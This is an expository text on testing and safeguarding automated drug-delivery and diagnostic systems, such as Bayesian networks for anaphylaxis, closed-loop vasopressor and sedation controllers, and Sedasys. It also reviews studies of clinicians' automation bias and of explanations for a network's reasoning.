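The patient records used for testing have to resemble the patients the system will be used on. Hospitals tend to record the cases that someone recognised, which are often the most obvious. If doctors gave adrenaline quickly, most of the stored readings may come from after the treatment. The tester has to cut each record off at the point where the system would have had to decide, but many records will not give times precisely enough to do this.

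A case collection also cannot show how often a recommendation will be right in practice, because the tester chooses the mix of patients. Suppose a system treats 98% of patients with anaphylaxis and 30% of those without it, as ALARM's table for vascular resistance implies. In a test with 300 patients of each kind, it would give adrenaline to 294 patients who need it and 90 who do not, so 77% of the doses would be correct. On a ward where 1% of patients have anaphylaxis, only 3.2% of the doses would be correct. To calculate this percentage for real use, the developer needs the incidence of anaphylaxis among unselected patients.

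Proofs can make a case collection more useful. In the previous section's invented example, the system recommends adrenaline exactly when the patient has a rash and also has low blood pressure or high airway pressure. Once the developer has proved this, the miss rate is simply the share of anaphylaxis patients who do not have that combination, and a doctor can count them in old records without running the software. By the example's own numbers, it is

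1 − 0.80 × (1 − 0.10 × 0.40) ≈ 23%

Most of these patients would be missed because they have no rash. Before asking any hospital for data, the developer would learn from the formula that the system cannot meet a 1% target.

It is harder to decide how many real cases a simulation should count for. If a developer treated simulation results as equal to 200 real cases without a miss, only 99 more real cases would be needed, or about 1 million patients instead of 3 million. But the figure of 200 is a judgement about how closely the simulation resembles real anaphylaxis, and running more simulations does not make that judgement more reliable. The developer can test it by comparing simulated readings with those of real patients, which again requires a collection of confirmed cases.

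## What limits and fallbacks does automatic drug delivery need?

No practical amount of testing can show that a network never makes a dangerous mistake, so a device that controls a pump needs limits that hold even when the network is wrong. Engineers have built closed-loop devices since the 1970s. Most are simpler than the AMTS because they keep one measurement near a target and make no diagnosis.

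### How delay makes a controller overshoot

Suppose a device gives noradrenaline to raise a patient's mean blood pressure from 60 to a target of 70 millimetres of mercury (mmHg). Each unit of the drug adds 1 mmHg, so the right dose is 10 units. Every minute, the controller measures the pressure and increases the dose by half the remaining gap to the target. If each change took full effect by the next reading, the pressure would rise to 65, 67.5, 68.75 and so on, without passing 70.

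Real drugs take longer. Felippe, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems*, give a delay of 3 to 5 minutes for changes to a noradrenaline infusion. With a delay of 3 minutes, the same controller behaves like this:

| Minute | Pressure | New dose |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 5 |
| 1 | 60 | 10 |
| 2 | 60 | 15 |
| 3 | 65 | 17.5 |
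| 4 | 70 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 77.5 | 11.3 |
| 9 | 71.3 | 4.4 |
| 12 | 64.4 | 10.9 |

For the first three minutes, the controller detects no response and keeps adding drug. When the pressure reaches 70, the dose is already 17.5 units, so the pressure overshoots. The controller then cuts the dose too far because of the same delay. These swings gradually die out, but with a delay of 4 minutes they would continue indefinitely.

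A more cautious controller could change the dose by a tenth of the gap each minute. It would not overshoot, but the pressure would take eight minutes instead of three to reach 65.

Most controllers for major surgery and intensive care use proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control. It sets the dose using the current gap between the measured value and the target, the total of that gap over time, and how fast the gap is changing. If the pump reaches its maximum rate or the sensor fails, the total keeps growing while the controller can't correct the gap, and the patient may get too much drug afterwards.

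Adjusting drug delivery to the trend in blood pressure can also make control less accurate. Felippe and colleagues describe a system for caesarean deliveries that gave drugs faster when blood pressure was falling. Its typical error was 13.1% of the target, compared with 9.5% for a simpler version without this feature. They suspect the system overreacted to noise in the finger-cuff readings.

The review also gives a total delay of 10 to 30 seconds for the fastest noradrenaline systems. This figure cannot include the 3 to 5 minutes the drug itself needs, so a designer should not use it to decide how quickly a controller may change the dose.

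### The right pressure for the wrong reason

Feedback corrects many errors in the dose, but not errors in the diagnosis. If a patient is twice as sensitive to noradrenaline as expected, the next few readings show it, and the controller reduces the infusion.

If a patient's blood pressure is low because of internal bleeding, a noradrenaline controller could hold it at 70 while the bleeding continues. Lopez, Marrero Bermudez and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration*, explain that the main treatment for shock from blood loss is fluid, with drugs that narrow the blood vessels as a possible addition. The controller would still score perfectly on the usual measure, time in the target range, and the normal pressure might delay the discovery of the bleeding.

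A network that first diagnoses the disease could prevent this by choosing fluid instead. But if the diagnosis is wrong, a controller that works as designed will still deliver the wrong treatment. In Douthwaite's copy of ALARM, a high wedge pressure raises the probability of hypovolemia when it should indicate heart failure. A system that used this diagnosis to start a fluid controller could steadily overload a failing heart.

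A developer therefore has to test the diagnosis and the controller separately, and then together. A controller's record with patients already diagnosed by doctors is weak evidence of how a device that diagnoses patients itself will perform.

### A sedation network joined to expert rules

The design of the sedation project from the previous section combined the two tasks. Gholami and colleagues started with a rule-based expert system meant to capture how skilled clinicians adjust drug doses to a patient's level of sedation. They then added probability theory, including Bayesian networks, to handle uncertain observations. They wanted to free nurses from constantly monitoring sedation.

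In such a design, the network might estimate an 80% probability that the patient is agitated, and a rule might increase the sedative if the patient is breathing well enough. A doctor can read the rule, and a solver can check it for contradictions. But the rule depends on the network's estimate, and the network missed 38% of the agitated patients in its test. The cause of the agitation also matters, because a patient who is restless from lack of oxygen could become calmer with more sedative while their breathing gets worse.

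The combined system probably never controlled a patient's sedation. The paper's abstract mentions no trial on patients, and a later review still listed closed-loop management of agitation as future research. *A comparison of propofol-to-BIS post-operative intensive care sedation* (Neckebroek, Ionescu and colleagues, 2018) studied a "Bayesian-based" method of giving the sedative propofol after surgery, but that method controlled only a single score of brain activity.

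The real system most similar to the AMTS may be a Russian one described in a conference poster, *Automatic system of diagnosing and treatment in intensive care unit* (Solodova, Sokolov and colleagues, 2015). It collected staff's answers to questions, analysed the patient's readings and proposed a diagnosis and treatment. After a doctor confirmed the treatment, the system started the infusions and adjusted their speed according to heart rate, oxygen level and blood pressure. It followed national clinical guidelines. The poster does not mention a Bayesian network.

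The researchers connected the system to 53 patients. Doctors accepted its diagnosis in 38 cases and did not confirm it in 2. The claim that it helps with diagnosis in 95% of cases is based on these 40 cases. The other 13 patients had conditions that the system did not cover, such as septic shock or a clot in the lung. When they are included, the system made an accepted diagnosis in 72% of cases. The poster reports no side effects, but with so few patients the true rate could still be as high as about 7%. A doctor also approved every treatment before it began, so the study does not show what would have happened without that approval.

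### Trials of devices that control one variable

The evidence is much stronger for devices that only keep a measurement within a target range. *Closed-loop vasopressor systems for hemodynamic control in perioperative and critical care settings* (Alvarado-Sánchez, Abril-Calderón and colleagues, 2026) combined randomised trials of automatic blood pressure control. In five trials with 176 patients, automatic control increased the share of time in the target range by 34 percentage points compared with manual adjustment. The share of time with low blood pressure fell by 18 percentage points.

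The trials did not show that these gains benefited patients. Major complications were 0.73 times as common with automatic control, but the 95% interval of 0.15 to 3.44 is compatible with a large benefit or a large harm. No trial found a significant difference in the length of intensive care. Most trials lasted only a few hours, and staff had chosen the drug and the target beforehand.

Alvarado-Sánchez and colleagues say that the pooled blood pressure results came only from patients having surgery, but their table includes a trial of 18 patients with severe brain injuries in intensive care. Eighteen patients are far too few to support long-term use there.

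Automatic insulin delivery has been tested more extensively. *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials with 786 participants. Automatic delivery kept blood glucose in the normal range for about five more hours a day. *Assessing the efficacy, safety and utility of fully closed-loop insulin delivery*, a 2026 protocol, describes a planned longer trial that would follow 224 adults for 26 weeks.

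Some insulin pumps have a simpler safeguard that only suspends delivery when they predict low glucose. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes* describes a trial in 38 children that compared such a pump with one that also adjusted the dose automatically. Automatic adjustment increased the time that glucose stayed in range by 6 percentage points in preschoolers and 14 in older children. Suspending delivery can prevent some overdoses but cannot correct a dose that is too low.

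Automation does not always improve control. *Clinical efficacy and safety of automatic remifentanil administration* reports a randomised trial in burn surgery that measured depth of anaesthesia with the bispectral index, a score calculated from brain activity. The score was on target 37% of the time with the automatic system and 43% with standard practice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Patients in both groups were too deeply anaesthetised about half the time.

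The medical setting also affects how much supervision a controller needs. *Chronic Alcoholism and Propofol Demand* describes a propofol system for endoscopy that reads BIS every five seconds and adjusts the dose to keep the score near 60. *Enhanced SynPID by Tracking Varying Targets Applied to General Anaesthesia* says an anaesthetist must supervise algorithms of this kind. The anaesthetist can take over within seconds, whereas the AMTS is supposed to work without one.

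### The approval and withdrawal of Sedasys

Sedasys was a commercial device that gave propofol during colonoscopies and examinations of the upper digestive tract. It let teams without an anaesthetist in the room use propofol, which is labelled for use only by people trained in general anaesthesia. The US FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2013) describes the device's safeguards in detail.

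A clinician chose the infusion rate, and Sedasys calculated a starting dose from the patient's weight. It monitored breathing, oxygen, heart rate and blood pressure, and regularly asked the patient to squeeze a handset in response to a sound or vibration. Several limits applied:

- The first maintenance rate could not exceed 75 micrograms per kilogram per minute.
- Staff had to wait three minutes between increases in the rate.
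- Staff could give an extra dose at the press of a button, but only once every 90 seconds.
- The device gave no propofol unless oxygen was available.

If the patient's oxygen saturation fell to 92%, Sedasys paused the infusion and later restarted it at a lower rate. If the patient stopped breathing or their oxygen fell further, it stopped the drug until a clinician restarted it. Low blood pressure set off an alarm but did not stop the infusion. The doctor had to diagnose the cause, because it might be a fainting reflex, and reducing the propofol might not be the right treatment for that.

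The extra doses were a gap in these protections. When Sedasys stopped the infusion because the patient was not breathing, staff could still give an extra dose, although the screen showed a warning. In the main trial, staff gave at least one extra dose in 77% of the colonoscopies with Sedasys, and these doses made up 27% of the propofol those patients received.

That trial compared Sedasys with the usual sedatives in 1,000 patients. The main measure combined how far oxygen saturation fell below 90% with how long it stayed there. During colonoscopies, it averaged 17.8 with Sedasys and 98.8 with the usual sedatives. The difference for upper endoscopies was smaller and not statistically significant. Because the two groups received different drugs, the trial cannot show how much of the benefit came from the automation. Sedasys also increased the oxygen supply automatically when saturation fell.

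Sedation became deeper than intended in 12 of 496 patients with Sedasys (2.4%) and 5 of 504 with the usual drugs (1.0%). The difference could be due to chance, but the FDA considered it a safety concern because the users were not trained in general anaesthesia.

An advisory panel voted 8 to 2 in 2009 for approval of Sedasys with conditions, but the FDA rejected the device, as AORN's *FDA Rejects Sedasys Computer-Assisted Propofol Sedation System* reported. The manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson subsidiary Ethicon Endo-Surgery, appealed. According to The Gray Sheet's *FDA To Re-Open J&J’s Rejected Sedasys PMA Without Dispute Panel Input*, the company withdrew its appeal when the FDA agreed to review the application again.

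The FDA approved Sedasys in May 2013, only for adults who were healthy or had mild disease. Users needed special training, and an anaesthesia professional had to be on site and immediately available. To lift the last restriction, the company had to run two more studies. One would enrol 866 patients and check whether staff responded to every alarm, and a single confirmed failure would keep the restriction in place. The other would enrol 7,430 patients to show, with 99% confidence, that an anaesthesia professional had to rescue no more than one patient in 1,000. By the previous section's method, about 4,600 patients with no rescues would be enough, but the plan allowed for one rescue if poor training had not caused it.

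The company's recall of SEDASYS ran from May 2015 to May 2016. ICIJ's *Recall of Device Recall SEDASYS* (2015) lists it as Class 1, the FDA's most serious category.

Ethicon withdrew from the business in March 2016 and denied that safety was the reason. Gapinski (2016) reports disappointing interest and a payment problem. Sedasys cost $150 to $200 per case, far less than an anaesthesia professional, but insurers typically paid for that professional separately, whereas the clinic had to pay for Sedasys from its fixed procedure fee. One Seattle hospital had used the device in more than 8,000 procedures and was sorry to lose it. The withdrawal therefore does not show that automatic sedation was unsafe, but the safety of Sedasys was never tested without an anaesthesia professional nearby.

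### Dose limits that do not depend on the network

The AMTS would need limits like those in Sedasys, and a fault in the network must not be able to change them. The adrenaline infusion in the second section ran at 7 millilitres an hour for a 70-kilogram patient. The designers might set the maximum at five times this rate, or 35 millilitres an hour. If the AMTS software enforces the limit, one bug could raise both the dose and the limit. Having a separate controller inside the pump enforce the limit avoids this.

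The limit also needs inputs separate from those used to set the dose. If staff enter the patient's weight as 154, in pounds instead of kilograms, and the pump calculates its maximum flow from the same entry, the maximum rises to 77 millilitres an hour. A flow limit would not detect a syringe with the wrong concentration, so the pump would also have to identify the syringe, for example from a barcode.

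A maximum dose reduces the harm from each mistake but not the number of mistakes, so the unit could also limit how often its devices give adrenaline. For example, if the devices treat more than one patient for anaphylaxis in a day, they could all switch to requiring confirmation.

The limit on one drug can also depend on the other. A simple interlock, a rule that blocks an action under certain conditions, could prevent automatic morphine for an hour after any adrenaline, so that the AMTS does not treat adrenaline's effect on the heart as a sign of light anaesthesia. The interlock would also need data on adrenaline that nurses give by hand.

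### Implausible readings and unfamiliar patients

Felippe and colleagues recommend checking whether each reading is possible, whether it has changed too quickly and whether it is recent, and having a rule for missing data. A controller can keep using the last value for a few seconds, but if it does so for several minutes, it may miss a serious change.

If the arterial pressure suddenly drops to 5 mmHg while the finger sensor still shows a strong pulse, the pressure line has probably come loose. If the pulse weakens as well, the patient may be dying. A check that rejected every sudden fall in pressure would discard the readings that matter most in anaphylaxis. It is safer for the system to compare sensors and call a clinician when they disagree.

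The AMTS could also abstain and call staff when a posterior is too close to the threshold. Suppose it abstains whenever the probability is between half and twice the threshold, which is 1% to 4% for a 2% threshold. ALARM's probability of anaphylaxis never exceeds 3.2%, so the AMTS would never give adrenaline. It would instead call staff to the 31% of patients with low vascular resistance. This is sensible for such a weak network, but it leaves the device with no useful role in treating anaphylaxis.

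Recognising unfamiliar patients is harder. A program can calculate how probable a patient's whole set of findings is and abstain if the figure is very low. But in the invented network with rash, low blood pressure and high airway pressure, only about one patient in 180 has all three findings:

0.01 × 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.60 + 0.99 × 0.04 × 0.30 × 0.10 ≈ 0.0055

A rule to abstain below 1% would exclude these patients, although they are the clearest cases of anaphylaxis. A better test is whether any disease in the network explains the findings well. Anaphylaxis does, because 43% of patients with it have all three findings.

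Neither test would recognise a septic patient in ALARM, because low vascular resistance is common in the network and nothing about the patient looks unusual, even though the network does not include sepsis. The designers would have to list such diseases in advance and add measurements that can identify them. The Russian system's 13 uncovered cases suggest that patients with diseases missing from a network might be a large share of admissions.

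### When stopping is the dangerous choice

Patients usually woke up when Sedasys stopped the propofol, but a patient's blood pressure can collapse within minutes if the AMTS stops adrenaline during anaphylaxis.

Stopping treatment can be much worse than continuing it, based on the numbers from the threshold formula. Suppose the AMTS loses its sensor readings while treating a patient with a 21% probability of anaphylaxis, and that the benefit of adrenaline is 50 times its harm. If the harm of an unneeded dose counts as 1, the expected loss is 0.21 × 50 = 10.5 from stopping and 0.79 × 1 = 0.79 from continuing. Continuing for a few minutes is clearly better, provided that someone comes to check the patient.

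For morphine, the balance usually tips the other way. A reasonable set of fallbacks might be:

| Event | Adrenaline | Morphine |
|---|---|---|
| Readings lost before treatment | Call staff urgently, with a dose ready | Do not start, call staff |
| Readings lost during an infusion | Continue at the last safe rate for up to five minutes, call staff urgently | Stop, call staff |
| Pump loses contact with the software | Same as above, controlled by the pump | Stop, sound the pump's own alarm |
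| Someone presses the stop button | Stop, sound an alarm until staff confirm | Stop |

The pump can detect a crash if the software sends it a signal every second. When the signal stops, the pump switches to the fallback by itself. Designers also have to decide what happens after five minutes, because an unmonitored adrenaline infusion can become dangerous too.

The fallback needs as much testing as normal operation. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* describes a trial in which automatic insulin delivery increased 26 dialysis patients' time in the target glucose range from 37.7% to 52.8%. One participant had severe low blood glucose during the automatic period, but while the algorithm was not running. A count of the algorithm's errors would leave out this episode, even though patients still depend on the device when the algorithm is off.

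A manual stop should cut the power to the pump motor directly, so that it works even if the software has frozen. The AMTS also needs a manual start, so that a nurse can give a standard dose at once, without software approval, if the network fails to recognise anaphylaxis. The Sedasys button shows the risk of such an override, so the pump's maximum dose should still apply.

Almost every fallback in the table ends with a person coming to the bedside. A hospital could let the AMTS give one standard dose of adrenaline without confirmation and require confirmation for further doses. This would limit the harm from a false diagnosis and give staff more time to respond in a real emergency. But the hospital would still need someone who can reach the patient within minutes and take over. Without such a person, the unsupervised treatment in Douthwaite's design has no safe fallback.

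### Interlocks that estimate the current risk

Fixed limits work badly for some patients. Suppose a morphine pump stops whenever oxygen saturation falls below 90%. A patient with chronic lung disease may normally have a saturation of 89%, so they would never get pain relief. A patient receiving extra oxygen may still have a saturation of 97% when morphine has slowed their breathing to a dangerous rate.

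Leite Júnior (2021), in *A Dynamic Risk Assessment Approach For Cooperative Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, proposes an interlock that uses a Bayesian network to estimate the patient's current risk. His main example is a pump that lets patients give themselves extra doses of pain medication. The network uses vital signs, other treatments, the patient's history and the quality of the sensors, and the device responds according to the level of risk. He tested the interlock in simulations of patients recovering from lung, heart, hip and knee surgery, with advice from medical experts, but not on real patients.

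Such an interlock could avoid stopping the pump unnecessarily or too late, but it brings back many of the problems that a fixed limit avoids. Its probability tables can contain errors, and its data may have the same bias as the diagnosis network's data. Leite Júnior uses different networks depending on whether the pump has an oxygen sensor, a breathing monitor or both, so a developer has to check each version.

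An engineer can test a fixed limit of 90% with a few readings around it, but an interlock with six inputs, each with five levels, has 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations. A program can run them all in seconds, but clinicians still have to define the right responses, at least through general rules such as "slower breathing never lowers the risk". Under Douthwaite's method, an interlock that can block adrenaline would also be as critical as the diagnosis network.

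For morphine, a designer can reduce this burden by setting a fixed upper dose limit that the network can lower but not raise. An error in the network could then cause unnecessary pain but could not permit a dose above the fixed limit. This design does not work for adrenaline, because lowering the limit can kill the patient. With adrenaline, the network could raise an alarm or request confirmation, but it should not be able to block a dose that a nurse has decided to give.

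## Can clinicians catch a wrong recommendation?

To catch a wrong recommendation, a clinician has to notice that something is wrong, have information that does not come from the system, have time to use it, and be able to change what happens next. These conditions are much easier to meet for some treatments than for others:

| Requirement | Antibiotic chosen over hours | Adrenaline needed within minutes |
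|---|---|---|
| Notice the error | The doctor reads the advice before prescribing | The nurse may be with another patient |
| Independent information | Examination, X-ray, sputum, a colleague's opinion | Rash, swelling, a drug the patient has just received |
| Time | Minutes to hours | A minute or two |
| Ability to act | Change the prescription now, or when the cultures come back | Stop the pump or inject adrenaline by hand, but a dose already given stays in the body |

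Requiring approval for every dose helps only with doses the system proposes. If the AMTS wrongly withholds adrenaline, its most severe failure, the nurse has no recommendation to reject. Someone has to notice the anaphylaxis by watching the patient, and staff may watch less closely once a device does it for them. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, mentions an intensive-care study suggesting that more automation can make clinicians less able to detect errors, but notes that the studies it found had not systematically tested this over time.

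Clinicians can also have less independent information than they think. If a pressure line comes loose, the network and the bedside screen show the same false reading. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that a common sepsis warning system may partly be detecting doctors' own suspicions. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders a blood culture, and the system counts the order as a sign of sepsis. The risk score rises, and the doctor may take this as confirmation of the original suspicion.

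### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed the suggested ratings came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made them up. To build trust, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

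| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. Nobody rated mammograms without a suggestion, so the difference in accuracy between correct and wrong suggestions combines the benefit of good advice with the harm of bad advice.

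*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* recorded readers' answers to X-ray examinations before and after they saw the AI's feedback. Correct feedback raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, while incorrect feedback lowered it by 4.8 points overall and by 9.6 points among students. The harm may have been smaller than in the mammogram experiment partly because readers had already chosen their own answers.

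Doctors with general training in AI can still be misled by wrong recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically, and they could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received unaltered recommendations. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If it came entirely from the three altered cases, the errors lowered scores on those cases by about 28 points.

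### Unsafe doses in a simulated intensive care unit

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to supervising a drug-giving device. The researchers put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward in London with a mannequin, a vital signs monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. For each of six patients with sepsis, the doctor chose doses of fluid and noradrenaline for the next hour, then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system, and could change the doses. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe, with far too much or too little of one or both treatments.

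The researchers also asked doctors whether they would stop each recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out. Doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. (The abstract gives 92% for unsafe recommendations, but this includes cases where doctors only asked for a senior opinion.) Senior doctors did not stop significantly more unsafe recommendations than junior ones, although juniors asked for a second opinion much more often. When the "nurse" argued for an unsafe recommendation, two of the 38 doctors, both junior, changed their minds and let it through.

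The 83% is probably too high for real use. The wrong doses were extreme, a third of the recommendations were unsafe, and the doctors had no other tasks. They also knew that nobody had yet tested the system on patients in real time. They had no time limit, and Festor and colleagues had allowed for about seven minutes per patient, longer than a nurse would have to decide whether to give adrenaline for anaphylaxis.

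Some bad advice is harder to spot than an extreme dose. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested advice from a real model that performed poorly in difficult cases. In the records of 6,928 patients, the model's recommendations looked better overall than the doctors' decisions. This advantage disappeared for patients with abnormal results in many organ systems, so doctors may get the worst advice for the patients they find hardest to treat.

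The researchers gave six such cases to 228 American critical-care doctors. A panel of five experts had rated every possible treatment, and the doctors saw one of three kinds of advice:

| What the doctor saw | Best-rated treatment chosen | If the doctor had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
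| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

None of the three groups differed significantly from doctors without advice, so the bad recommendations did no clear harm overall. Doctors who saw a single recommendation often changed it slightly, for example by keeping the recommended fluid and adjusting the drugs that support blood pressure, and this often turned a poor plan into a good one. But they chose the exact treatment recommended in 27% of decisions, compared with 8% without advice. This increase was not clearly smaller when the advice was poor. A hospital that counted only how often doctors followed the advice would miss the partial changes.

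### How to explain a network's reasoning

If clinicians could see why a network reached its conclusion, they might find it easier to recognise a mistake. Kyrimi, Mossadegh and colleagues (2020), in *An Incremental Explanation of Inference in Bayesian Networks for Increasing Model Trustworthiness*, describe a program that explains a posterior in three steps. It first removes each finding in turn, recalculates the posterior and measures how far it has moved. If the probabilities of a diagnosis's states are p₁, p₂ and so on with all the findings, and q₁, q₂ and so on without one of them, the distance is

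D = √(½ × sum over states i of (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

The invented network from the section on proofs can serve as an example. For a patient with a rash, low blood pressure and no rise in airway pressure, it gives a 21% probability of anaphylaxis:

| Finding removed | Probability without it | Distance | Effect of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rash | 1.3% | 0.26 | Supports anaphylaxis |
| Low blood pressure | 8.2% | 0.13 | Supports anaphylaxis |
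| Normal airway pressure | 38% | 0.13 | Counts against it |

The program lists the most influential findings, grouped by whether they support the conclusion. A clinician also needs to know which findings the decision depends on. With a treatment threshold of 9%, leaving out the low blood pressure finding would cancel the recommendation, but leaving out the normal airway pressure finding would not, although the two are about equally influential by the distance measure. A nurse with time to check only one instrument should therefore check the blood pressure monitor.

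The second step shows the unobserved variables that connect the findings to the diagnosis. To keep this list short, the program considers only the diagnosis's parents, its children and the children's other parents. In ALARM, an explanation of a raised probability of anaphylaxis would include vascular resistance. The third step shows how each important finding affected these intermediate variables.

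Kyrimi and colleagues applied the method to a network that predicts coagulopathy, a failure of the blood to clot, in injured patients. For one patient, the network gave a probability of 11%. The explanation listed the findings that raised the risk, which were blood in the chest, reduced consciousness, a high-energy injury and at least 500 millilitres of fluid before arrival. It also listed those that lowered the risk, which were a systolic blood pressure of 168, low lactate and no long-bone fracture. The second step reported a 95% probability of normal blood flow to the tissues and a 49% probability of severe injury.

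Testing findings by removing one at a time can miss important ones. If either of two findings is enough to establish a diagnosis, removing just one changes nothing, so both look irrelevant. Testing every combination would solve this but could take too long in an emergency.

An explanation can expose some errors in the network. With Douthwaite's copy of ALARM, for example, it would list a high wedge pressure as evidence for hypovolemia, when it is actually evidence against it. But an explanation cannot include a disease that is missing from the network, such as sepsis. And if a damaged table stops the system from ever recommending adrenaline, an explanation won't show this unless a clinician thinks to ask why adrenaline wasn't recommended.

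### Do explanations help clinicians find errors?

A clinician can like an explanation without trusting the system more, and greater trust does not necessarily help clinicians detect errors. In a pilot study with 16 clinicians and ten real cases (one passage of the paper swaps these numbers), Kyrimi and colleagues tested whether clinicians liked the explanations and whether the explanations increased their trust. The clinicians assessed each patient and said what they would do next, then answered again after seeing the network's prediction, which came with an explanation in half of the cases.

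Clinicians rated 65% of the explanations as clear, though many found them wordy, especially the third step. They trusted the prediction no more with an explanation than without one, and their planned next steps were the same. For patients who had coagulopathy, clinicians who saw an explanation rated the disorder as more likely than those who saw only the prediction. This difference was barely statistically significant and was one of several comparisons.

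The study could not show whether explanations help clinicians detect errors, because the researchers chose only cases that the network got right. In such a test, an explanation that makes clinicians accept every recommendation looks like a success. *Improving Sepsis Prediction in the ICU with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* argues that seeing a network's causal chain strengthens doctors' confidence in it, but that confidence makes the network more dangerous when it is wrong.

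Later research on explaining networks has concentrated on whether people understand the explanations. *What is understandable in Bayesian network explanations?* (Butz, Schulz and colleagues, 2021) surveyed how people interpreted four kinds of explanation. *Explaining Bayesian Networks in Natural Language using Factor Arguments* (2024) compared a new method with the incremental method, but its 25 participants worked in computer science and engineering. They rated how easy each explanation was to follow and whether it helped them understand the change in probability.

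Studies of other AI systems have looked more directly at how explanations affect decisions, with discouraging results. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to choose doses for patients with sepsis. AI advice shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 millilitres an hour, and the same advice with a simple explanation shifted it by 85. Doctors who said the explanations were useful did not follow the explained advice more closely than other doctors did.

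In the London simulation, the screen showed four kinds of explanation beside each recommendation. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024, *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*) had usable eye-tracking data for 19 of the doctors. When a recommendation was unsafe, these doctors looked at it more, but they did not look clearly more at the explanations. They also did not look back more at the patient's chart or monitor. They may simply have noticed that the recommended dose was far from the one they had just chosen. With so few doctors, the study could have missed a moderate increase in attention to the explanations.

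In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, misleading answers from a language model often failed to improve doctors' diagnoses or made them worse, and showing the model's reasoning did not reduce this effect. That reasoning was quite different from a list of findings in a small network, so the result does not prove that explaining a Bayesian network is useless. A developer who claims an explanation is a safeguard would still have to test it with wrong recommendations.

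### When clinicians reject correct advice

Clinicians also ignore advice that would have helped. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), doctors who could use a language model did worse than the model did alone. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) built a language model system that compared its own assessment with the doctor's and pointed out disagreements. Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources and 82% to 85% with this system. The model alone scored about 87%, so the system closed most of the gap between the doctors and the model.

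Some doctors may never start using a system. After their 2023 experiment, Nagendran and colleagues asked participants to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to use AI for sepsis prescriptions. Senior doctors averaged 2.2 and doctors in training 2.6. Several participants said that the factors listed in the explanations did not make physiological sense.

Overrides are hard to interpret. In the prescription software mentioned earlier, only about 5% of alerts led to a changed prescription, but many of the others may have been trivial and rightly ignored. Suppose one recommendation in 100 is unsafe, and doctors stop advice at the rates in the London simulation. Of 1,000 recommendations, they would stop about 8 of the 10 unsafe ones and 287 of the 990 safe ones, so about 97% of their overrides would block safe advice. Some of those 287 overrides could still be reasonable, since a safe dose is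 not always the best one. Pressing staff to override less might also prevent the eight overrides that stopped unsafe advice.

For an antibiotic, rejecting good advice often does little harm, because the doctor's own choice may also work. With adrenaline, it can be fatal. In the earlier example with a 2% threshold, out of 10,000 patients the AMTS would treat 98 who need adrenaline and 2,970 who do not. If clinicians stopped 29% of the correct doses and 83% of the unnecessary ones, the result would be:

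| | Without a veto | With a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Unnecessary doses | 2,970 | 505 |
| Anaphylaxis patients left untreated | 2 | 30 |

The veto prevents 2,465 unnecessary doses but leaves 28 more patients with anaphylaxis untreated. It does more good than harm only if the benefit of a needed dose is less than about 87 times the harm of an unneeded one (2,465 / 28.4), so it is worthwhile at the ratio of 50 used for the 2% threshold. The London rates come from unhurried decisions about other treatments, so a hospital would have to measure its own rates before relying on this result.

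### A safeguard, or someone to blame?

The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* says that the final judgement remains the physician's responsibility. This is reasonable because a doctor can examine the patient, knows things that are not in the network, and has a professional duty to that patient. Someone who has to answer for a decision may also check it more carefully. One doctor in the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues spent longer thinking about the patient because it felt as if someone were watching and judging the decision.

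One objection to requiring approval is that it can give clinicians responsibility without control. For example, a nurse might have one minute to approve adrenaline for a patient with a 3.2% probability of anaphylaxis. The nurse cannot inspect the probability tables in that time and may not know that sepsis is missing from the network. An investigator could later blame the nurse for missing the error if the dose was harmful, or for ignoring the system if the nurse refused a dose the patient needed. In both cases, the developer can attribute the outcome to the nurse's decision.

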